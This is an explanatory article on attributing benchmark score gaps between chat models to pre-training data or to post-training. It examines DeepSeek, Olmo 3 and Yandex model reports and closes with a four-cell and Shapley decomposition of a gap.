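# Tracing Benchmark Gaps Between Chat Models to Pre-training Data or to Alignment

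## How chat models are trained and what the two kinds of benchmark measure

A chat model is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, trained to answer requests in conversation. Developers and outside testers compare chat models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Two models of about the same size often differ by several points, and the developers who publish the scores usually offer a reason. They tend to attribute a gap on a test of facts, such as TriviaQA, to the amount of web text in one model's training, and a gap on a test of free-form answers, such as AlpacaEval, to alignment, the later training that makes answers helpful and well presented. Each explanation links a score to one stage of training, so judging it takes some knowledge of both the stages and the scoring.

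### From web text to base model

Few developers publish the data for every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, is a convenient example.

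Pre-training begins with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. For Instella-MoE, a model from the chip maker AMD, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, give a loss of roughly 1.7 at the end of pre-training. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the correct next token. Nobody marks any sentence as a fact to remember. A model that gives "Navarone" a high probability after "The Guns of" has stored something about a film title because doing so lowered the loss.

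The Olmo 3 pre-training mixture holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76% of it, academic PDFs nearly 14% and program code 7%. Most of the remainder is mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%. To select the web pages, Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion documents and kept 9.7 billion after filtering and removing duplicates. They then favoured science and software topics and repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times. The number of web tokens therefore doesn't show which pages a model was trained on or how often.

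In the decay phase, the last part of pre-training, developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and usually switch to more carefully chosen data. Ettinger and colleagues call their version midtraining. They trained on 100 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. The data contained filtered web pages, code, mathematics, question-answer pairs and some instruction data of the kind used in post-training. These tokens equal less than 2% of the pre-training total, yet the 7B model's average on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during the phase. They then produced the base model by training on a further 50 billion tokens, with long documents mixed in, so that it could handle longer inputs.

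### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, whether or not the text is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right fact, but post-training changed the text around it.

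Post-training usually has three parts. One is supervised fine-tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example conversations, so that it learns to reproduce good answers. Olmo 3 Instruct used 2.15 million prompts with answers. About 300,000 of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the others covered mathematics, code, safety, tool use and more. Ettinger and colleagues started this stage from a copy of Olmo 3 that had already been fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning, because this raised the scores. So even in a fully documented model, "the alignment stage" can include more than alignment, such as training on reasoning.

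Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Olmo 3 was trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, compared with the model's own probabilities before this stage. The chat version used about 260,000 pairs. In many of them, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the better answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the worse one. The better answers tended to be longer, which teaches a model to be wordy, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens.

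In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a checker scores them. Training raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average and lowers that of the others. For mathematics, the checker compares the result with a known solution, and for code, it runs tests. For general chat, another language model grades the answer between 0 and 1. This grader closely resembles the judges in open-ended benchmarks, so part of the training optimizes for something very close to what those benchmarks measure.

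| Stage | What goes in | What training optimises | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, papers, code | Probability of the next token | 5.93 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Decay phase | Selected web text, code, mathematics, question-answer pairs | The same, at a falling learning rate | 100 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | Probability of the example answer | 2.15 million examples | 2.9 million examples |
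| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | Margin of the better answer over the worse | 260,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checker | Average score of the model's own answers | 172,000 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

Pre-training uses far more text than fine-tuning. If each of Olmo's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples were 1,000 tokens long, they would total less than 0.04% of the pre-training text.

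### Tests of recalled facts

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions and answers gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. In a sample of 200 questions, nearly 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the test mostly covers documented people, places and things. Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA as a reading test and supplied about six documents with each question. People testing language models now commonly leave the documents out, so the model has to produce the answer from its parameters alone. They use Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google's search engine, in the same way.

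Scoring is by exact match. A program removes capitals, punctuation and articles from the model's answer and checks whether the rest equals one of the accepted answers. This is inexpensive and avoids subjective judgment, but a chat model that puts the correct answer in a full sentence gets no credit unless the tester's program can extract it. Testers of base models put several solved examples into the prompt to show the expected format. Lambert warns in *Lecture 12* that a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. A low score on a knowledge-heavy benchmark can therefore mean that the model lacks the facts or that it gave its answers in the wrong format, and post-training strongly affects format.

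### Tests of free-form answers

Open-ended benchmarks use requests that many different answers could satisfy. In one MT-Bench item, the model must write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. A strong language model acts as the judge and scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlignBench uses the same kind of grading for requests in Chinese. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the judge instead compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score reflects how often the tested model wins.

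Judge models tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore has a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. Ettinger and colleagues use this version. A judge in these tests can still mark an answer down for a factual error, such as a wrong date, but no item tests factual knowledge alone.

The two kinds of benchmark also differ in how much their scores vary between runs. During the development of Olmo 3, Lambert and his colleagues ran each benchmark three times on 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. If two models are tested once each, a two-point gap on AlpacaEval is barely larger than the gap that variation between runs would typically produce, while on MMLU it is about six times as large.

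### Why MMLU belongs to neither group

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains four-option questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. One asks for the GDP per capita of the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and the options are about $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000. Lambert calls such questions trivia more than intelligence, and says that MMLU tracked pre-training knowledge well. However, a model that never stored the figure could still rule out the extremes by reasoning from what it knows about the period. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and other questions require calculation.

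A model's familiarity with the question format also affects its score. Ettinger and colleagues gave base models the same Natural Questions items as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Olmo 32B scored 49.0 on the open-ended version, compared with 39.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen led 79.9 to 78.0. Both versions tested the same facts, so the ranking depended on the format.

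In a separate trial, a partly trained model was trained for another 10 billion tokens, either on web text alone or on an equal mix of web text and multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. The mix gave a higher MMLU score than web text alone (58.8 against 55.6) but a slightly lower average on a group of tests without lettered options (52.5 against 53.4). The Reddit questions provided subject matter as well as practice in the format, so the trial does not cleanly separate the effects of the two, but new knowledge alone is unlikely to have raised the MMLU score while lowering the other average. An MMLU gap between models is therefore weak evidence that they differ in stored facts, unless they had similar practice with multiple choice.

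### Why comparisons match models by size

A model that answers without documents relies on facts stored in its parameters, and the number of parameters limits how many facts it can store. The two Olmo 3 base models, 7B and 32B, were trained on the same pre-training mixture, though the 32B model stopped slightly earlier, at 5.5 trillion tokens. It still scored 49.0 on Natural Questions, against 32.6 for the 7B model. On SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a passage containing the answer, the 32B model scored 94.5 and the 7B model 93.5. Both SQuAD scores are near the ceiling, so the test could miss some difference in reading skill, but the much larger gap on Natural Questions is consistent with a difference in stored facts. It would be a mistake to attribute that gap to web text.

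A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, because each token passes through only some of its parameters. Instella-MoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters in total but uses 2.8 billion for any one token. The number used per token largely determines how much computation the model needs, while the number of facts it can store plausibly depends more on the total. For a fair comparison, two models should match on both numbers.

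### The rule of thumb

Many practitioners summarise this as a rule that facts come from pre-training and the manner of answering comes from alignment. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities, and the superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger version of the same idea. The rule is appealing because pre-training supplies almost all of the text, and because the two answers about the president in 2006 differ as we would expect if it were true.

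The scores of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B after each training stage only partly fit this account. Preference training nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, from 21.8 to 43.3, and changed the MMLU score by just two points. But the score on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 16.5 to 20.7 with preference training and then fell by nearly a third, to 14.1, after reinforcement learning, with no change to pre-training. We can't tell from the scores whether the model lost the facts or kept them and stopped producing them when asked.

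The pre-training half of the rule also needs qualifying, because training on more text does not always improve factual recall. Olmo 2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens and its successor on about 6 trillion, yet the older base model scores higher on Natural Questions, 37.4 to 32.6. Ettinger and colleagues attribute a slight decline in general knowledge to the new mixture's emphasis on science, mathematics and code.

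The rule is best treated as a hypothesis with two predictions. Two models that share a base model and differ only in post-training should score nearly the same on knowledge-heavy benchmarks. Two models of the same size with different pre-training but identical post-training should score nearly the same on open-ended benchmarks.

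## Explanations given in model reports: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and DeepSeek-V2

In June 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for programming, and compared it with its general chat model, DeepSeek-V2. The coder model scored lower on TriviaQA, and its larger version also scored slightly lower on three tests of free-form answers. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, attributed the TriviaQA gap to web data and the free-form gap to alignment. They gave each explanation in a single sentence and tested neither, but they published enough about the training to allow a partial check.

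### One checkpoint, two kinds of training

DeepSeek-V2 comes in two sizes: the full model has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token, while V2-Lite has 16 billion and uses 2.4 billion. Zhu and colleagues built a coder model at each size on essentially the same architecture, so each coder model matches its general counterpart in both total parameters and parameters used per token.

DeepSeek started the coder models from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, taken from the DeepSeek-V2 run after 4.2 trillion tokens. It then continued pre-training for another 6 trillion tokens on a different mixture of 60% source code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language. The natural-language text came directly from the DeepSeek-V2 corpus. The code corpus held about 1.17 trillion tokens and the mathematics corpus 221 billion, so training on 3.6 trillion tokens of code and 0.6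 trillion of mathematics took roughly three passes over each corpus.

The developers also trained the 16B coder model to fill gaps in existing code, by moving a passage from the middle to the end in half of the documents. They trained the 236B coder model only on ordinary next-token prediction.

Post-training also concentrated on code and mathematics. For supervised fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues combined 20,000 code examples and 30,000 mathematics examples with a sample of DeepSeek-V2's general instruction data. The set had 300 million tokens, and they trained on 1 billion, or a little over three passes. For reinforcement learning, they collected about 40,000 prompts, all related to code or mathematics. The reward for mathematics came from known answers. For code, they trained a reward model on the results of running the programs, because some problems had too few test cases to show reliably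 whether a program was correct. They describe the 236B chat model's post-training only as a "general-purpose alignment stage" and do not describe the 16B chat model's.

### The scores and the two explanations

Zhu and colleagues tested all four finished models with the same procedure. The table gives their scores on the relevant tests, with the two coder models' leads and deficits. Scores are percentages except on MT-Bench and AlignBench, which use a ten-point scale.

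| Test | 16B chat | 16B coder | Difference | 236B chat | 236B coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.2 | 59.5 | −5.7 | 86.7 | 82.3 | −4.4 |
| Natural Questions | 35.5 | 30.8 | −4.7 | 53.4 | 47.5 | −5.9 |
| MMLU | 55.7 | 60.1 | +4.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | +1.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 11.40 | 38.10 | +26.70 | 41.60 | 65.00 | +23.40 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.85 | 17.74 | +0.89 | 38.90 | 36.92 | −1.98 |
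| MT-Bench | 7.37 | 7.81 | +0.44 | 8.97 | 8.77 | −0.20 |
| AlignBench | 6.02 | 6.83 | +0.81 | 7.91 | 7.84 | −0.07 |

Both coder models trail by four to six points on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Zhu and colleagues comment only on the 16B pair, writing that its coder model falls behind on knowledge-intensive tests "primarily due to the relatively smaller amount of web data" in pre-training.

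On open-ended tests, the 236B chat model slightly outscores the 236B coder model on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and AlignBench, but trails it by 23 points on Arena-Hard. The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 paper states that the chat model's advantage "can be attributed to the general-purpose alignment stage". It attributes the coder model's lead on Arena-Hard to the test's many questions involving code, mathematics or reasoning.

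### How much general text each model had

If the amount of web data caused the TriviaQA gap, the coder model must have trained on less of it than the chat model. Both coder models trained on 10.2 trillion tokens. The general DeepSeek-V2 corpus supplied 4.2 trillion of these before the switch and 1.8 trillion (30% of 6 trillion) afterwards, for a total of 6.0 trillion. That is less than the 8.1 trillion tokens Zhu and colleagues list for the 236B chat model, but more than the 5.7 trillion they list for the 16B one.

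| Trillions of tokens | 16B chat | 16B coder | 236B chat | 236B coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus, first 4.2 trillion | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| General corpus, after that point | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| General corpus, total | 5.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Added code and mathematics | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| General corpus as a share of all training | 100% | 59% | 100% | 59% |

In the 236B pair, the coder model was trained on 2.1 trillion fewer tokens of general text than the chat model, about a quarter less. But Zhu and colleagues offered their explanation for the 16B pair, where the coder model was trained on 0.3 trillion more tokens of general text than the chat model. If scores depended only on the volume of general text, the coder model should have matched the chat model on TriviaQA or scored slightly higher.

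This sum counts the whole general corpus as natural language, although it almost certainly contains some code and mathematics. Correcting for that widens the coder model's advantage at 16B. If a fraction w of the general corpus is natural language, the chat model had 5.7w trillion tokens of natural language and the coder model had 4.2w + 1.8 trillion, because the later 1.8 trillion was natural language only. The coder model's advantage is therefore 1.8 − 1.5w trillion tokens, which is 0.3 trillion if w is 1 and grows as w falls. At 236B the same correction shrinks the chat model's advantage, from 2.1 trillion tokens if w is 1 to 1.3 trillion if w is 0.8.

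The sizes of the gaps do not closely follow data volume either. Averaged over TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the coder model trails by 5.2 points at 16B, where it had no shortfall in training data, and by 5.15 points at 236B, where it had a large one. However, comparing gaps in points can mislead when the baseline error rates differ. On TriviaQA, the coder model's error rate was one sixth higher than its counterpart's at 16B (40.5% against 34.8%) and one third higher at 236B (17.7% against 13.3%). By this measure, the gap is larger at 236B, and the missing data could account for part of it.

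### What the arithmetic assumes

The 16B result depends on where the 5.7 trillion tokens came from. The calculation assumes that V2-Lite trained on the same corpus as the full model, in the same proportions, and that the 16B coder model branched off from V2-Lite's run. Both are natural readings of the training description, but Zhu and colleagues state neither directly. If DeepSeek gave V2-Lite a mixture with much more web text, the chat model could have had the larger amount.

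Repetition matters more. The coder models' later 1.8 trillion tokens came from the same corpus as the first 4.2 trillion, so some documents may have appeared twice. In the extreme case, if all of the later tokens were repeats and all of the chat model's last 1.5 trillion were new, the 16B coder model would have had 4.2 trillion tokens of distinct general text, 26% less than the chat model's 5.7 trillion. The amount of text could then again explain the gap, but the relevant amount would be the number of different documents, which Zhu and colleagues do not report.

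The order of the data could also matter, because later training can weaken what a model learned earlier. The chat models trained on general text throughout, whereas 70% of the coder models' last 6 trillion tokens were code and mathematics.

A more generous reading is that Zhu and colleagues used "relatively" to mean that web text formed a smaller share of the coder model's training, which is true at both sizes. General text made up 59% of the coder model's whole run and only 30% of the part after the checkpoint. If share matters, the coder model should trail in both pairs, and it does. But the coder model was trained on at least as much general text as its 16B counterpart, so this explanation needs a mechanism by which a smaller share would hurt. Code and mathematics might take up capacity that would otherwise hold facts, or the long gaps between mentions of a fact might make it harder to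 retain. A developer who thinks the amount of web text matters would add more at the end of the run, while one who thinks its share matters would cut the code.

### Other possible causes of the TriviaQA gap

The TriviaQA scores were measured after the models had gone through different post-training. Zhu and colleagues publish base-model scores only for code, so readers cannot tell from their results whether the gap existed before post-training. It may have arisen during post-training. In the Olmo 3 scores described earlier, reinforcement learning alone cut the score on a test of short factual questions by nearly a third. The coder models' reinforcement learning included no general questions.

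Other scores in the same comparison suggest that missing facts were not the only problem. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the 16B coder model scored 28.7 and the chat model 42.8. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this 14-point gap, which is more than twice the gap on TriviaQA. Yet the coder model scored higher than the chat model on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam test. A loss of knowledge is unlikely to cause that pattern. Trouble with the answer format is a plausible cause, because the AGIEval prompts contained no solved examples, while the MMLU and C-Eval prompts contained five. The TriviaQA prompts also contained five, which makes a format problem less likely there but does not rule it out.

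CLUEWSC tests whether a model can identify the noun a Chinese pronoun refers to, which requires almost no factual recall. The coder models trail on it by 3.5 points at 16B and 4.0 at 236B, nearly as much as on TriviaQA. The code-heavy training may therefore have weakened the models' general command of language, and their lower TriviaQA scores may be one result.

The gap-filling task probably does not explain the deficit on factual questions. Only the 16B coder model was trained on it, and the 236B pair shows much the same deficit.

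### Whether alignment explains the open-ended scores

The 16B pair provides a check on the second explanation. If general-purpose alignment gives a chat model an advantage over a model aligned on code and mathematics, the 16B chat model should have shown it, but the 16B coder model leads on all three tests that Zhu and colleagues cite. Its leads on MT-Bench and AlignBench are larger than the chat model's leads at 236B. On AlignBench, which uses a ten-point scale, the 16B coder model leads by 0.81 points, while the 236B chat model leads by 0.07.

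The explanation could still hold in two ways. The small chat model may not have had the same alignment stage, since Zhu and colleagues mention that stage only for the 236B model, and a simpler or shorter post-training would explain why it scored lower than the coder model. Alternatively, alignment may have helped at both sizes, but at 16B the coder model's extra 4.5 trillion tokens of pre-training helped more. The 16B coder model had 79% more total training than its chat counterpart, while the 236B coder model had only 26% more. Both accounts are reasonable, but in either case the explanation of the 236B gap depends on aspects of training that the comparison does not hold fixed.

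The two post-training recipes also differed less than the explanation implies. The coder models' fine-tuning data included a sample of the general instructions written for DeepSeek-V2, so the coder models had some training on everyday requests. The largest known difference is in the reinforcement learning prompts. The leads are also small. The two-point lead on AlpacaEval is close to the variation that the Olmo developers measured between repeated runs, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

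Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-Coder-V2's large win on Arena-Hard to the subject matter of the questions, but its narrow losses on the other tests to DeepSeek-V2's alignment. This reasoning looks selective, because a better-aligned model should gain on Arena-Hard as well. Subject matter alone could explain all four results, if the coder model wins where the questions involve a lot of code and mathematics and breaks even or loses slightly elsewhere. Base-model scores would help to separate these explanations, but none exist for these tests, which require a model that can hold a conversation.

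At the end of June 2024, DeepSeek moved its chat model onto the coder model's base, according to its announcement of V2.5, which merged the two lines that September (DeepSeek, 2024). According to DeepSeek's change log, the chat model's Arena-Hard score rose from 41.6% to 68.3% with the June upgrade, above the original coder model's 65.0%. This suggests that much of the coder model's advantage on Arena-Hard came from its base, although DeepSeek may also have changed the post-training in the same upgrade.

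Later scores on the other tests also weaken the idea of a stable chat advantage. DeepSeek's model card for V2.5 lists the June chat model beside a July update of the coder model. The chat model still led on AlpacaEval 2.0 (46.6 to 44.5), but the coder model had moved ahead on MT-Bench (8.91 to 8.85) and AlignBench (7.91 to 7.88). V2.5 scored higher than both on all four open-ended tests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the Chinese questions

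At the end of 2024, DeepSeek explained another gap in factual knowledge, this time between its new model and those of other companies. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions in English, it answered 24.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 28.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company attributed the gap mainly to "design focus and resource allocation", saying that it had assigned more training tokens to Chinese knowledge.

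This explanation is better than the one for the coder model in one respect, because it can also be checked against a different test. A model that devoted its training tokens to Chinese knowledge should do well on Chinese questions. On Chinese SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 59.3% and Claude at 51.3%. DeepSeek already had both sets of scores when it wrote the explanation, so it was not forecasting the result, but a low Chinese score would have counted against the explanation.

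DeepSeek-V3 scores 13.3 points below GPT-4o in English but 5.5 points above it in Chinese. Too few parameters or too little computation would tend to lower both scores, so neither could produce this reversal by itself. Some cause specific to language must be involved, but it need not lie in pre-training. More Chinese in the post-training data could also help a model produce Chinese facts, and DeepSeek's comparison can't separate the two stages because it gives scores only for finished models.

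DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the share of Chinese text in their training data, so outsiders cannot check the claim that DeepSeek-V3 had "more" of it. DeepSeek-V2 offers a rough comparison. From DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V3, the SimpleQA score rose from 9.0 to 24.9 and the Chinese SimpleQA score from 48.5 to 64.8, gains of about 16 points each. If the developers had shifted tokens from English to Chinese knowledge between the two models, the Chinese score would probably have risen more than the English one. The similar gains suggest that the emphasis on Chinese was not new, but they do not refute the explanation, because the new model was nearly three times as large and was trained on many more tokens, and both changes could have raised the English score.

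Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B is another example of why total training volume is a poor guide to benchmark scores. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 20% more than DeepSeek-V3, but, as DeepSeek itself points out, it scored more than 16 points lower on Chinese SimpleQA, at 48.4%. This does not show that DeepSeek's data were better, because Qwen 2.5 72B has about a ninth as many parameters.

### Computation and parameter counts in the later DeepSeek models

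By the end of 2025, DeepSeek gave a different reason for the same kind of deficit. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), Liu, Mei and colleagues wrote that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less computation. They planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training. Their claim could not be checked at the time, because their main results table contains no test devoted to recalled facts and Google had not published how much computation it used to train Gemini 3.0 Pro, the proprietary model they name as the example.

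DeepSeek's next models allow an indirect check. A common estimate puts the computation for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters used per token and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 counts two arithmetic operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the adjustments. If V3.2 is credited with only the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3, from which it descends, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its later training would raise that figure somewhat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴, about a quarter less.

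Flash's base model recalled facts about as well as V3.2's or better, although its smaller amount of training computation should have made it worse if computation determines recall. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek compared the two base models under identical settings. Flash scored 30.1 against 28.3 on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 33.9 against 27.1 on FACTS Parametric, another test of facts recalled without documents. On TriviaQA it scored slightly lower, 82.8 against 83.3. Flash also has fewer total parameters, 284 billion against 671 billion. DeepSeek credits better data, architecture and training methods, without saying how much each contributed. It also trained Flash on more than twice as many tokens, a difference that isn't visible in the estimate of total computation.

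The same DeepSeek researchers attribute a much larger gap to parameter count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Its base model scored 55.2 on SimpleQA-Verified, 25 points above Flash, and 62.6 on FACTS Parametric, almost 29 points above. They write that they expected this because models with more parameters retain more knowledge during pre-training.

This explanation has the strongest support of those considered here. Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, from the same corpus and on largely the same schedule. The difference was already present in the base models, so post-training did not create it. It was also concentrated in recalled facts. After post-training, and without extended reasoning, the two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU (83.0 for Flash and 82.9 for Pro), but on SimpleQA-Verified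 Flash scored 23.1 and Pro scored 45.0. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the total number of parameters from that of the number used per token, or either from the effect of computation, which by the same estimate was almost four times as high for Pro.

Even here, the factual score depends on how much the model reasons as well as on its stored knowledge. When DeepSeek let the finished models reason at maximum effort before answering, with no change to their parameters, Flash rose from 23.1 to 34.1 on SimpleQA-Verified and Pro from 45.0 to 57.9. Flash's 11-point gain is twice the TriviaQA gap that Zhu and colleagues had attributed to web data.

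A factor can look decisive simply because it differs between the two models being compared. Parameter count fits the gap between Flash and Pro, but it would predict the wrong winner between Flash and V3.2.

### A developer that searched its own corpus

Yandex, the Russian search company, went further than DeepSeek and looked for the missing facts in its training data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, November 2026) describes the work. The model has 80 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion for each token and had 17.5 trillion tokens of general pre-training. As with DeepSeek-V3, whether it scored above or below the model it was compared with depended on the language. On WikiWebFacts, Yandex's own set of short Russian factual questions, it scored 86.5% against 83.2% for the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On TriviaQA, which is in English, it trailed 79.0% to 89.4%.

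DeepSeek's own TriviaQA score for the same base model, also with five solved examples in the prompt, was 82.8, which differs from that last figure by 6.6 points. Yandex used a judge model to grade the answers, while DeepSeek required an exact match. The difference comes from testing alone, and it exceeds both of the TriviaQA gaps in the 2024 coder comparison. Zhu and colleagues applied one method to all their models, which protects their comparison from the worst of this problem, but exact matching could still have penalised one model's phrasing more than the other's.

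To find out why its models missed questions, Yandex first gave a smaller model access to web search. This model clearly outperformed a larger one without search, so the facts were available online. The team then retrieved useful pages for the benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding those pages raised the factual scores, and checked whether the corpus contained them. Only 35% were in the final corpus. Filters had removed another 24% from the raw collection, and the remaining 41% had never been in it. The team kept the retrieved pages out of the later training data because using them would have tailored the model to the test.

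Unlike the DeepSeek reports, this provides direct evidence for a pre-training explanation. It identifies missing pages and shows that adding them helps. It does not show that every wrong answer came from a missing page, since a fact can appear on many pages besides a search engine's top results.

Yandex responded by doubling its raw collection, improving the filters, and adding rewritten versions of factual pages. This worked in short runs. In much longer runs on a larger corpus, the expected improvement in factual scores did not appear, and some of these runs scored lower than the short ones. The team attributed this to the larger total number of documents, which made each useful fact a smaller part of the training. Making more passes over the data did not solve the problem. Rewriting a broader set of factual pages raised the score on HardMultiQA, a harder Russian test, by about 3 points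 in a short run.

Yandex's explanation resembles the more generous reading of what Zhu and colleagues wrote about the coder model, that the share of web text matters more than the amount. After the checkpoint, general text made up 30% of the 16B coder model's training data and all of the chat model's, so facts from that text came up less than a third as often per token. Yandex's experience makes such an effect credible. But its long and short runs differed in the corpus and the amount of training, and some of the short runs started from a model that Alibaba had already trained, so it remains the team's interpretation that relative frequency explains the disappointing runs.

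## What it means to attribute a gap to one training stage

Yandex could look for missing pages because it had its own corpus. Readers of a model report usually have only two scores, from chat models that differ in both pre-training and post-training. How many points each stage contributed is a well-defined question, but answering it requires scores from two more models, which developers rarely train.

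### Four models, two of them missing

Let Y(p, a) be the benchmark score of a chat model with pre-training p and post-training a. Call the higher-scoring model A and the other B, and write 1 for a stage as A's developer ran it and 0 for the same stage as B's developer ran it. A published comparison then gives Y(1,1) and Y(0,0). A four-cell design also trains the two mixed models:

| | B's post-training | A's post-training |
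|---|---|---|
| B's pre-training | Y(0,0), published | Y(0,1), missing |
| A's pre-training | Y(1,0), missing | Y(1,1), published |

The missing cells matter because a stage's effect is a comparison with an alternative. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define it as the finished model's performance minus the performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage's updates. This definition suits a search for the origin of a fault, but it is less useful for explaining a gap between two chat models. Skipping pre-training would leave post-training to work on an untrained network, so the definition would attribute nearly all of each model's performance to pre-training. For a gap between models A and B, the relevant alternative to A's pre-training is B's pre-training.

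### Two ways to split the gap

One way to get from model B to model A is to change the pre-training and then the post-training:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)].

The left bracket is the effect of pre-training under B's post-training, and the right bracket is the effect of post-training on A's base. Changing the post-training before the pre-training gives

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)],

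where the left bracket is now the effect of post-training on B's base, and the right bracket is the effect of pre-training under A's post-training. Both equations always hold, because the extra term cancels, but they can credit pre-training with different numbers of points. The difference between the two pre-training effects is the interaction:

I = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

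Comparing the two post-training effects gives the same expression. If I is zero, each stage adds the same number of points no matter which version of the other stage it is paired with, and the order doesn't matter.

The Shapley split, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages the two orders. Pre-training's share is

½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + ½[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)],

and post-training's share follows the same pattern. The two shares always add up to the whole gap, because each stage receives half of the interaction.

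The attribution depends heavily on the missing cells. Suppose model A scores 65 and model B scores 59. Every row below is compatible with those scores.

| A's base, B's post-training | B's base, A's post-training | Pre-training effect, changed first | Pre-training effect, changed last | Interaction | Shapley split (pre-training, post-training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 and 1 |
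| 60 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 5 |
| 59 | 59 | 0 | 6 | +6 | 3 and 3 |
| 62 | 62 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| 65 | 65 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 3 and 3 |

If the missing cells are 64 and 60, pre-training explains 5 of the 6 points. If those two scores are swapped, alignment explains 5. If both are 59, neither stage raises the score alone, and the whole gap comes from their interaction. This could happen if A's base model has stored more facts but only A's post-training gets the model to state them. If both are 65, changing either stage alone closes the gap, perhaps because each stage teaches the answer format that the test requires.

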